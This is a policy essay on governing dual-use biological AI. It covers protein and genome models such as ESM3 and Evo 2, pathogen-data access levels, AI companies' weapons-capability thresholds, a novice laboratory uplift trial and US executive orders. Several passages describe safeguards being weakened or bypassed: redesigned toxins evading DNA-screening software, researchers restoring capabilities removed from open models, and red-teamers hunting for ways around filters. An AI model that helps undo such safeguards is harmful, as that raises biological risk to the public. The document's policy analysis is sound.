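Dual-use review fits these two studies better than it fits the training of a model, because each study had a plan that an expert could have assessed in advance. The MegaSyn team set out to generate toxic molecules, and the Microsoft team set out to learn whether redesigned toxins could get past a safeguard. The Fink committee's list and the 2026 policy both include helping an agent escape detection, though the drafters may have been thinking more of medical tests than of software that checks DNA orders.

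If the U.S. Government extended review to computational work based on a project's stated purpose, the review would most readily cover the researchers who investigated misuse and could miss the people who built the tools. The scientists behind the open-source protein software wanted to help design useful proteins, and MegaSyn's developers wanted to find medicines, so neither group would have listed finding new toxins as its purpose.

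Such a rule could discourage the research that finds weaknesses, because only developers who study misuse would have anything to report, and they might wait months for permission. A fast, confidential review would reduce this problem, as would a known office where researchers could report their findings. IBBIS hopes to provide something like this for AI developers, so that the people who need to respond hear about a discovery before the paper comes out.

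Good intentions do not make the results harmless, though. A file of hazardous designs is just as useful to a thief if its author meant it as a warning, and a misuse study may gather in one place what an attacker would otherwise have to work out. That is a good reason to review investigators' plans and control their results, even when their motives are good.

Developers who only build models are in a different position, because their tools may have dangerous uses that nobody has looked for. A committee reviewing MegaSyn in 2020 would have seen software designed to avoid toxicity, and would have learned more only if someone had tried what the company's scientists tried a year later. Misuse studies are therefore one of the few ways to find out what a reviewer should expect from a model. Before 2022, a drug-discovery company could also honestly say that it had never thought of reversing a toxicity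 model. That would be much harder to say now, which makes it harder to avoid the Fink committee's duty to take reasonable steps.

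## Models trained on biological sequences, from ESM3 to Evo 2

MegaSyn's developers did not think about misuse until a government laboratory invited them to. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two much larger models, considered it before release and left viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful to an attacker. Their work is also about as close to the definition of dual-use research as AI development gets. Training models on proteins or genomes is clearly life-science research, and it falls outside mandatory review in the United States mainly because it involves no physical agent.

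### What the two models learn

EvolutionaryScale, a public benefit company (a business with a stated social purpose), released ESM3 in 2024. According to the company's announcement, *ESM3*, the developers described each protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, then hid parts of these descriptions and trained the model to fill them in. After training on billions of proteins, ESM3 can complete a description that is mostly missing, so a scientist can specify a fragment of a protein and have the model propose the rest.

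The company tried this on the proteins that make some jellyfish glow. It made 96 of the model's designs in the laboratory, and one glowed dimly even though its sequence was very different from that of any known natural protein. ESM3 generated another 96 designs from that one, and several were about as bright as natural proteins. The brightest shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. EvolutionaryScale estimates that natural evolution would take over 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

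Evo 2 works with whole genomes. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, built it with the chipmaker Nvidia and scientists at Stanford and two University of California campuses. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes to predict the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that Evo 2 distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations in a breast cancer gene with over 90% accuracy. It can also write new DNA sequences the length of a simple bacterium's genome, although length alone doesn't show that the DNA would work in a cell.

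EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but kept the largest version, with 98 billion, on its own computers. Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. According to Arc Institute's update *Evo 2*, by March 2026 users had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from one popular website, and the training data more than 48,000 times.

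### Leaving out the viruses

EvolutionaryScale removed virus data from the training set of its small open model, along with some proteins from organisms on a federal list of dangerous agents, according to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The filtering had little effect on the model's performance outside virology. On a standard test of predicting protein shapes, it scored 0.80 out of 1, against 0.82 for an unfiltered model of the same size. When the company compared both models' predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, the filtered model did substantially worse on viral proteins and about equally well on the others.

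Arc left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. Its 2026 update mentions only viruses, though its 2025 announcement said the exclusion covered "pathogens" of humans and other complex organisms, which could suggest that disease-causing bacteria were left out too. The exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. When Arc's testers had it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

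These results describe the models as their developers released them, but anyone can modify a model they have downloaded. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that other scientists undercut a similar exclusion in the first Evo model within weeks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since restored some of Evo 2's missing ability.

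An exclusion therefore gives much weaker protection in an open model than in one that stays on the developer's computers. It may still be worth making, because it has few drawbacks and stops people who would not bother to modify the model. The later experiments also measured predictions on a computer, and making a working virus takes much more than better predictions.

### Sixteen working viruses

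Arc kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in Evo 2's training data. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used the Evo models to design complete phage genomes. Of the 285 designs they tested in the laboratory, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and slowed the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Arc Institute calls these viruses the first AI-designed organisms validated by experiment. The researchers hope that custom phages will treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

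A few months earlier, a National Academies committee had concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the available tools could help design single molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that the data needed to train a tool to do so did not exist. The committee had gathered its evidence in public meetings between August and October 2024. Hie, a senior author of both Evo 2 and the phage study, had written the committee's background paper on AI models.

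The phage result makes only part of that judgment out of date. A model can now write a complete viral genome that works, but the designs were modelled on close relatives of a well-studied phage with only 11 genes, so the team did not start from scratch. A virus that spreads among people would also have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another, none of which the study tested. Still, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) note in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that the study has raised concerns about similar work on small viruses with pandemic potential.

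In the phage study, training the models, generating genomes and choosing 285 of them produced only files. Laboratory work with viruses began when the team built those genomes and tested them on bacteria. Under the July 2026 policy, a federally funded institution would have to evaluate the laboratory work as work with a possible biological agent, while the earlier steps would count as purely computational. The phage experiments would probably pass easily, since a virus that kills only certain bacteria is unlikely to do serious harm to society.

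About 94% of the designs failed, and nobody knew beforehand which would work. This supports Lynda Stuart's view that an AI design is a hypothesis until someone makes it. But a laboratory that can test a few hundred designs doesn't need most of them to succeed. Arc also wants to connect its models and experiments in "an iterative read-write-think loop", which would make it harder to review the two separately.

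### From dangerous experiments to dangerous capabilities

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the experience behind dual-use policies to AI models. They matched each outcome that the 2024 US policy listed for laboratory research with AI abilities that could help bring it about, and called these abilities "capabilities of concern".

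For example, the policy listed making a pathogen more transmissible, and the matching capability is designing changes that would do so. The policy also listed making a pathogen or toxin harder to detect, which matches the capability Microsoft's researchers studied, designing sequences that DNA-screening software would miss. In May 2025 the authors considered only one of their examples, generating versions of a virus that escape immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated.

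Pannu and colleagues prefer capabilities to lists of pathogens because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet and can make people less alert to new dangers. They would keep lists for controlling access to actual organisms, and would test first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. A toxin can kill many people but does not spread from person to person, so the designs in the MegaSyn and Microsoft studies would have lower priority.

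To use the idea, an evaluator would turn each capability into a test that suits the type of model. The developer would decide in advance which results are unacceptable and how to respond to them, such as by restricting access. Question banks work for chatbots but not for a model that produces only DNA, so Evo 2's developers adapted an existing benchmark of mutation effects. The hardest part is confirming a worrying result without making something dangerous, so the US government has asked researchers to develop tests that use harmless substitutes.

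With this approach, a reviewer can look directly at what a model does, without deciding whether it counts as a biological agent. But a test needs a finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money and may be eager to publish. This matters less for specialised models, because their developers know the purpose from the start. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEscape, which its developers built to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity. They could have told a reviewer that before training began, while the developers of a broad model like Evo 2 could have given only a rough guess.

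### What protein designers promised

In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published *Responsible AI x Biodesign*, a statement of values and commitments. Its signatories promised to evaluate their AI systems for "meaningful safety and security concerns" before release and to work together on methods for doing so. More than 100 people had signed by 2025, including two who co-wrote the capabilities paper, and Hanke and colleagues put the number at nearly 200 in 2026.

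The statement did not define the capabilities signatories should look for, and they had not agreed on what counts as a rigorous test. A laboratory could keep the promise with months of work or an afternoon's discussion. Individuals made the promise, so it doesn't commit the universities and companies that employ them.

There is little public evidence about whether signatories have kept their commitments. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. According to Hanke and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI analyzed more than 1,100 biological models and found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

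That figure doesn't show how many developers broke their promises, because most biological models pose no substantial risk and may need no safeguard, many of their developers may never have signed, and a developer can evaluate a model without adding a safeguard. EvolutionaryScale and Arc did both. But without a record of who tested what, outsiders can't tell whether a signatory that reported no concerns tested its model at all. Academic developers have few reasons to volunteer this information, since they are under pressure to publish quickly and share their models openly.

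### Five levels of pathogen data

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed acting earlier, by controlling the most worrying data before developers can train on it. Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote the proposal, had also worked on Evo 2. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

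| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| **BDL-1** | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of use |
| **BDL-2** | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics infect new hosts, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Users must also prove who they are |
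| **BDL-3** | What makes viruses likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, with secure computing |
| **BDL-4** | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening beforehand, with the tightest monitoring |

Under the proposal, scientists would work with data in the top two levels in "trusted research environments". A scientist sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and the data's custodians check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. A developer could train a model in such an environment, but if the data were especially hazardous, the model's weights could not leave it.

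Under this proposal, a developer's obligations would depend on the training data, not on whether the developer was a biologist, whether a model counted as an agent, or who paid for the work. Developer A, the university group, would need permission to train on restricted new data about viral proteins. So would Developer B, the company with a general-purpose model, even though it takes no federal life-science money. Both could train on anything in BDL-0 without permission. That would include bacteriophage genomes, so the proposal would not have restricted the phage study. It would not cover MegaSyn either, because the levels apply to data about pathogens, not chemicals.

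The biggest limit of the proposed rules is that they would apply only to newly created data. The virus sequences that Arc left out of Evo 2 were already public and would stay public, so the rules would not have stopped Arc from including them. The proposal could slow future gains in what models can do with viruses, but it would not reduce what developers can achieve with existing data.

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health could start with rules of its own.

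Bloomfield and colleagues designed this system partly in response to the failings of dual-use review. They think US policy is too vague when it asks scientists whether an outcome is "reasonably anticipated". But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable" a model to learn something. They expect the board to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, scientists classifying data would face much the same uncertainty as those applying US policy.

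### Open science and enforcement

Biologists have good reasons to share data about viruses. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one of its team's earlier models to data on the virus that causes COVID-19, and that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. But predicting which variants will escape immunity is also one of the capabilities of concern.

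Bloomfield and colleagues accept that openness should be the default. They reply that nearly all biological data would stay unrestricted, and that governments should lift controls on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. They also argue that controlling data could make it safer to publish models, because a developer who leaves out hazardous data would have less reason to fear that someone else will add it back. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

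The outbreak exception helps, but scientists also need to build and test their tools between outbreaks. BDL-1 is also broader than the authors' emphasis on a narrow set of data suggests. It appears to include every new genome of a virus that infects a plant or animal, so a laboratory that sequenced a new tomato virus would have to manage access to the sequence. The controls at that level are fairly light, but they would apply to a lot of ordinary research. Starting with levels 3 and 4 would avoid most of this burden while still covering the data that worries the authors most.

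The exclusions in ESM3 and Evo 2 suggest that a model's abilities follow closely from its data, at least for now. But the upper levels mostly cover data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which assumes that a model cannot easily work out that behaviour from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and reproduce, citing the phage study as an example. They agree that they would have to revise the levels if larger models make good predictions for human viruses.

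Enforcement would be hard even if the levels were right. Files are easy to copy, and a laboratory in a country without such rules could post the same kind of data publicly. Secure computers powerful enough to train large models are also expensive. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary from July 2026, adds that when a company or state trains a model on undisclosed data, outsiders cannot easily judge what the model might do.

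The authors want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform so that small laboratories can comply. They admit that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, and they expect governments to see a common interest in doing so. Their best argument for controlling data is that there are fewer places to watch, because producing new data about dangerous viruses takes skilled staff, money and a suitable laboratory, while many people can obtain computing power and code. That advantage may shrink because, as Pannu and colleagues point out, automated laboratories are doing a growing share of the work of producing data.

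## General-purpose models and their developers' work in biology

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 knew from the start that they were working in biology. Developer B, the company with a general-purpose model, trains one system for coding, law, customer service and other uses, and finds out after training how good it is at virology. No American dual-use policy requires the company to check. The leading companies check anyway, under safety policies they wrote themselves. Some have also begun their own biology work, which brings them closer to the organisations that dual-use policies were written for.

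### Thresholds for help with weapons

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

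For a CB-1 model, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, lets trusted users apply for exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and guards the model's weights against theft. For a CB-2 model, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. The company does not have to stop training or withhold the model at either threshold.

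OpenAI also sets two capability levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This requirement is closer to dual-use review because it applies while the work is under way. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and described this as a precaution.

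Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for biological and other unconventional weapons if it would help attackers with modest resources enough to severely increase the expected harm. Google also uses a lower alert threshold to identify models that are getting close to that level, and reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

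All three companies base their thresholds on what a person could do with the model, so they do not need to decide whether model weights are a biological agent or whether the government funded the training. Those two criteria exclude most AI work from American dual-use review. The companies' thresholds also cover chemistry, so they would not exclude a model with MegaSyn's abilities merely because its products were synthetic.

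But a company can rewrite its own threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

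In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that finding might have been enough for the model to reach CB-2.

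### Where the latest Claude models stand

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one. Anthropic (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models the company had "conservatively" placed at CB-1. Experts who tried to misuse the model to develop new weapons found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 a broader set of biology safeguards, which restrict some dual-use research.

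The lower threshold no longer distinguishes between new Claude models. Anthropic applies CB-1 even to Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast model it released in October for work like summarising documents. It based that decision on automated tests alone, without the human exercises it runs for its most advanced models.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next, more capable model on November 9. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

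Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main evidence from human participants. They had 16 hours to work with the model on a problem involving either bacteriophages or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying what was new and which technical details mattered.

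Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, agreed with the decision but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also wanted to know what result would have changed the decision. That is hard to answer because CB-2 is defined in words, with no score attached, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will decide such questions. Without a pass mark fixed beforehand, an evaluator can always find another weakness in the model.

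The safeguards have also led Anthropic to review biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It loosened the restrictions in August 2026. Life scientists who want the full abilities of Mythos 5.2 can apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A virologist might therefore pass a university's dual-use review and then need a company's permission to use its model, although no outside body had to approve the model's training.

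### A trial with 153 novices

The thresholds depend on uplift, and the best public evidence about uplift in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

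Participants had five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Scientists use the virus in gene therapy, and it is not known to cause disease. Participants received safety training and a list of objectives but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

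The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner.

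Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

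This result does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does count against the more alarming predictions, because the trial would probably still have detected an enormous benefit.

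Several findings may explain why strong test scores did not lead to laboratory success. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble spotting the errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

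The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the tasks into one complete project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, newer models might give more help than those used in the trial, which are now well over a year old. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants had nothing comparable to Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do.

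### What experts gain

Most of the newer evidence comes from the companies' own exercises, which rely more on experts and planning than on novices doing laboratory work. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes asking specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

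In a second exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

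This is some of the strongest evidence that a general-purpose model can partly replace scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But the exercise was small and done on paper. Every team had the model, so the comparison with working unaided relies on the participants' opinions. A convincing plan may still fail in a laboratory, as most of the phage genomes designed with the Evo models did.

Automated tests are less helpful here because some are now too easy for the models. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions involving images, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by their scores on this test, yet the novices who used them rarely finished. Anthropic plans to retire another test, on evading DNA screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

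The models seem to be most helpful to people who already know a lot. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Its own science fellows had to draw on their expertise to phrase useful questions. That fits what happened to the novices in Cambridge. So a company cannot learn much from a trial with undergraduates about what its model would do for a well-funded team.

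Help for novices and help for experts pose different problems for dual-use policy. A model that teaches a beginner an established technique spreads existing knowledge, which institutional review of new research was never designed to control. If it instead helps a specialist discover how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it contributes to new research of the kind the Fink committee wanted reviewed in advance. The developer most resembles a dual-use researcher in this second case, but the public evidence about such help is thinner and comes mostly from developers.

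### When a developer becomes a research institution

In early 2026 OpenAI reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The process used cell extracts instead of living cells, so it probably involved no biological agent as American policy defines one. But it was not purely computational, so a federally funded institution that used the same arrangement to study a virus could not rely on the July 2026 policy's sentence about in silico research.

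In 2024, OpenAI also announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI models could help people with laboratory tasks. It later worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with AI.

Anthropic employs protein designers who estimate that Mythos 5 speeds up parts of the drug-design process roughly tenfold, according to R&D World. The estimate deserves some caution because they are judging their own company's product, but it does show that Anthropic itself uses the model for biology. Anthropic also worked with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of how well its models predict and design biological sequences. One test compares the models with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

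A company that develops general-purpose models can become a research institution gradually. Selling a chatbot that answers biologists' questions probably doesn't make it one, since the customers do the research. Measuring how much the chatbot helps them plan experiments looks more like life-science research, and a staff team that designs new proteins is plainly doing such research, even if it does no laboratory work. Once the company directs a robot laboratory, it can hardly claim that it only makes software, at least for that project.

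By that point the company probably meets the July 2026 policy's definition, but it has no duties under the policy unless it receives federal life-science funding. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a large biology department on private money and remain outside the policy. A modest federal grant for one project would bring all the company's life-science research under the policy, even though the grant wouldn't make any of that research more dangerous.

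Under such a grant, the protein designers' projects would clearly need evaluation, but it would be less clear whether training the company's main model would. Training the next Claude or GPT would involve some of the same people, and perhaps data from their experiments, but the company could argue that this was general software development. The argument weakens as more of the training serves biology. A developer that trains its model on results from its own laboratory is doing what the university group called Developer A does with viral proteins, but on a larger scale.

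### Who decides, and on what evidence

The companies' safety reviews now perform some of the functions of a university's institutional review entity. The table compares the review entity, under the July 2026 policy, with Anthropic's process.

| | Anthropic's review | Institutional review entity |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The committee assesses the project, and the funding agency decides whether to pay for it |
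| **When** | During training and before release | Before the agency funds the project |
| **On what evidence** | Tests of the model, and exercises with experts | The research plan and what experts expect from it |
| **With what independence** | Staff do the assessment, and outside review is mostly optional | The institution appoints the committee, but a separate government-wide body reviews potential DGOF research |
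| **What can follow** | Filters, restricted access or a delay | A changed plan or no federal money |

Anthropic has better evidence of what its models can do than a university committee has about a proposed experiment. Its staff test several versions of a model during training, bring in outside specialists and publish many of the results, whereas the committee has to estimate what an experiment will do from a description of it. A committee that read only the training plan for Mythos 5.2 would have learned very little about the model's abilities in biology.

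Anthropic's process is weaker on independence. Its own experts write the periodic Risk Report on the dangers of all its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

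Anthropic has promised to seek outside reviews more often, but its policy requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut important information from the public report. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without Anthropic having to bring in an outside reviewer. The Trust can ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report and that it should next time.

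Other outsiders must rely on what the company publishes. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for one CB-2 decision and pointed out that the decision depended heavily on exercises with people, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

OpenAI also makes the final decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or adding protections, and the company's leadership then decides. At both companies, people with a commercial interest in releasing a model judge whether it is safe enough. A university has an interest in winning grants, but it does not make the final decision on a federally funded project.

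One lapse shows that self-reporting can miss problems, or at least delay their disclosure. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models over eleven months while the biological-weapons filters were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as more serious than the parts of the Risk Report that got most of the attention. The danger was probably limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But the filters are the main protection that CB-1 calls for, and the public learned of the gap from a report that comes out every three to six months. By contrast, a federally funded scientist whose work may have become DGOF research has 24 hours to report it.

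A workable arrangement exists between these two systems, and Hong and colleagues used something like it. A commercial ethics board approved their trial, mainly to protect the participants. A separate panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The panel was not fully independent, because two funders each had a seat on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. But it allowed people who understood viruses to stop publication, whereas the reviewers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot stop a release.

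### Anticipating what a model will be able to do

American dual-use policy has long relied on what reviewers can "reasonably" anticipate, which in the 2024 version meant any outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This standard seems unworkable for a general-purpose model, because even its developer learns what it can do by testing it.

It is hard to predict how much a model will help people with biology tasks, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a companion to Hong and colleagues' study. Before the results were known, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted, on average, that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters knew which kinds of model and task were involved, yet they overestimated both figures and wrongly expected the AI group to do better. A review committee asked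 about a model that did not yet exist would have had less information.

Companies can be surprised by their own models too. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, after placing earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. OpenAI uses the same two levels for biology. Newer models are not always more helpful, however. Biology experts who tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5, and in some cases less.

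Still, the 2024 test requires much less than an accurate forecast. A developer that has placed its last several models at CB-1, including a small one, can hardly call it unlikely that its next large model will be placed there too. A CB-1 result is now about as easy to anticipate as many results in virology. CB-2 is less certain, but after Anthropic had called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, the chance that some successor would reach the CB-2 threshold was surely more than trivial. The test was much harder to apply a few years ago, when a developer had no similar model to compare with.

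A reviewer could therefore start from the previous model's results and ask how much larger or more specialised the next one will be. That first estimate may be wrong, so the reviewer would also need to check versions from partway through training. Anthropic already tests such versions, so it would mostly need to share the results with someone outside its chain of command rather than invent new tests.

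Even then, the reviewer would be predicting an ability, whereas the policies list changes to a pathogen. The ability would lead to such a change only if a user had bad intentions and enough skill. The intentions are no longer hypothetical. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request for help making a virus more harmful. How many such people could finish the work is much less clear. The one large laboratory trial tested beginners with models from 2025, and no comparable public trial has measured what a skilled team could do with late-2026 models.

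## Laws that classify the model instead of the researcher

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are promises that they can rewrite. Some governments have put a similar idea into law by imposing duties on the developer of any model that is large or capable enough, regardless of the developer's profession or who funded the model.

### The 2023 order on "dual-use foundation models"

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it became good at them. The order's examples were "substantially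 lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

A model met the definition even if safeguards such as filters kept users away from a dangerous ability, which makes sense because filters can fail.

A developer can't test for these abilities until a model exists, so the order based its reporting rules on the computing power used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but most of a general-purpose model's training covers other subjects, so a much smaller specialised model could plausibly match it in biology.

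The lower threshold did not fit the definition well. It applied to "any model", but the duty to report applied to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". A model trained only on proteins was arguably not trained on "broad data", and the open version of ESM3 has far too few parameters to meet the definition. A company with a small protein model could therefore have argued that it did not have to report.

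Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, but officials would have heard about a private company's model before training began, which dual-use research policy has never required.

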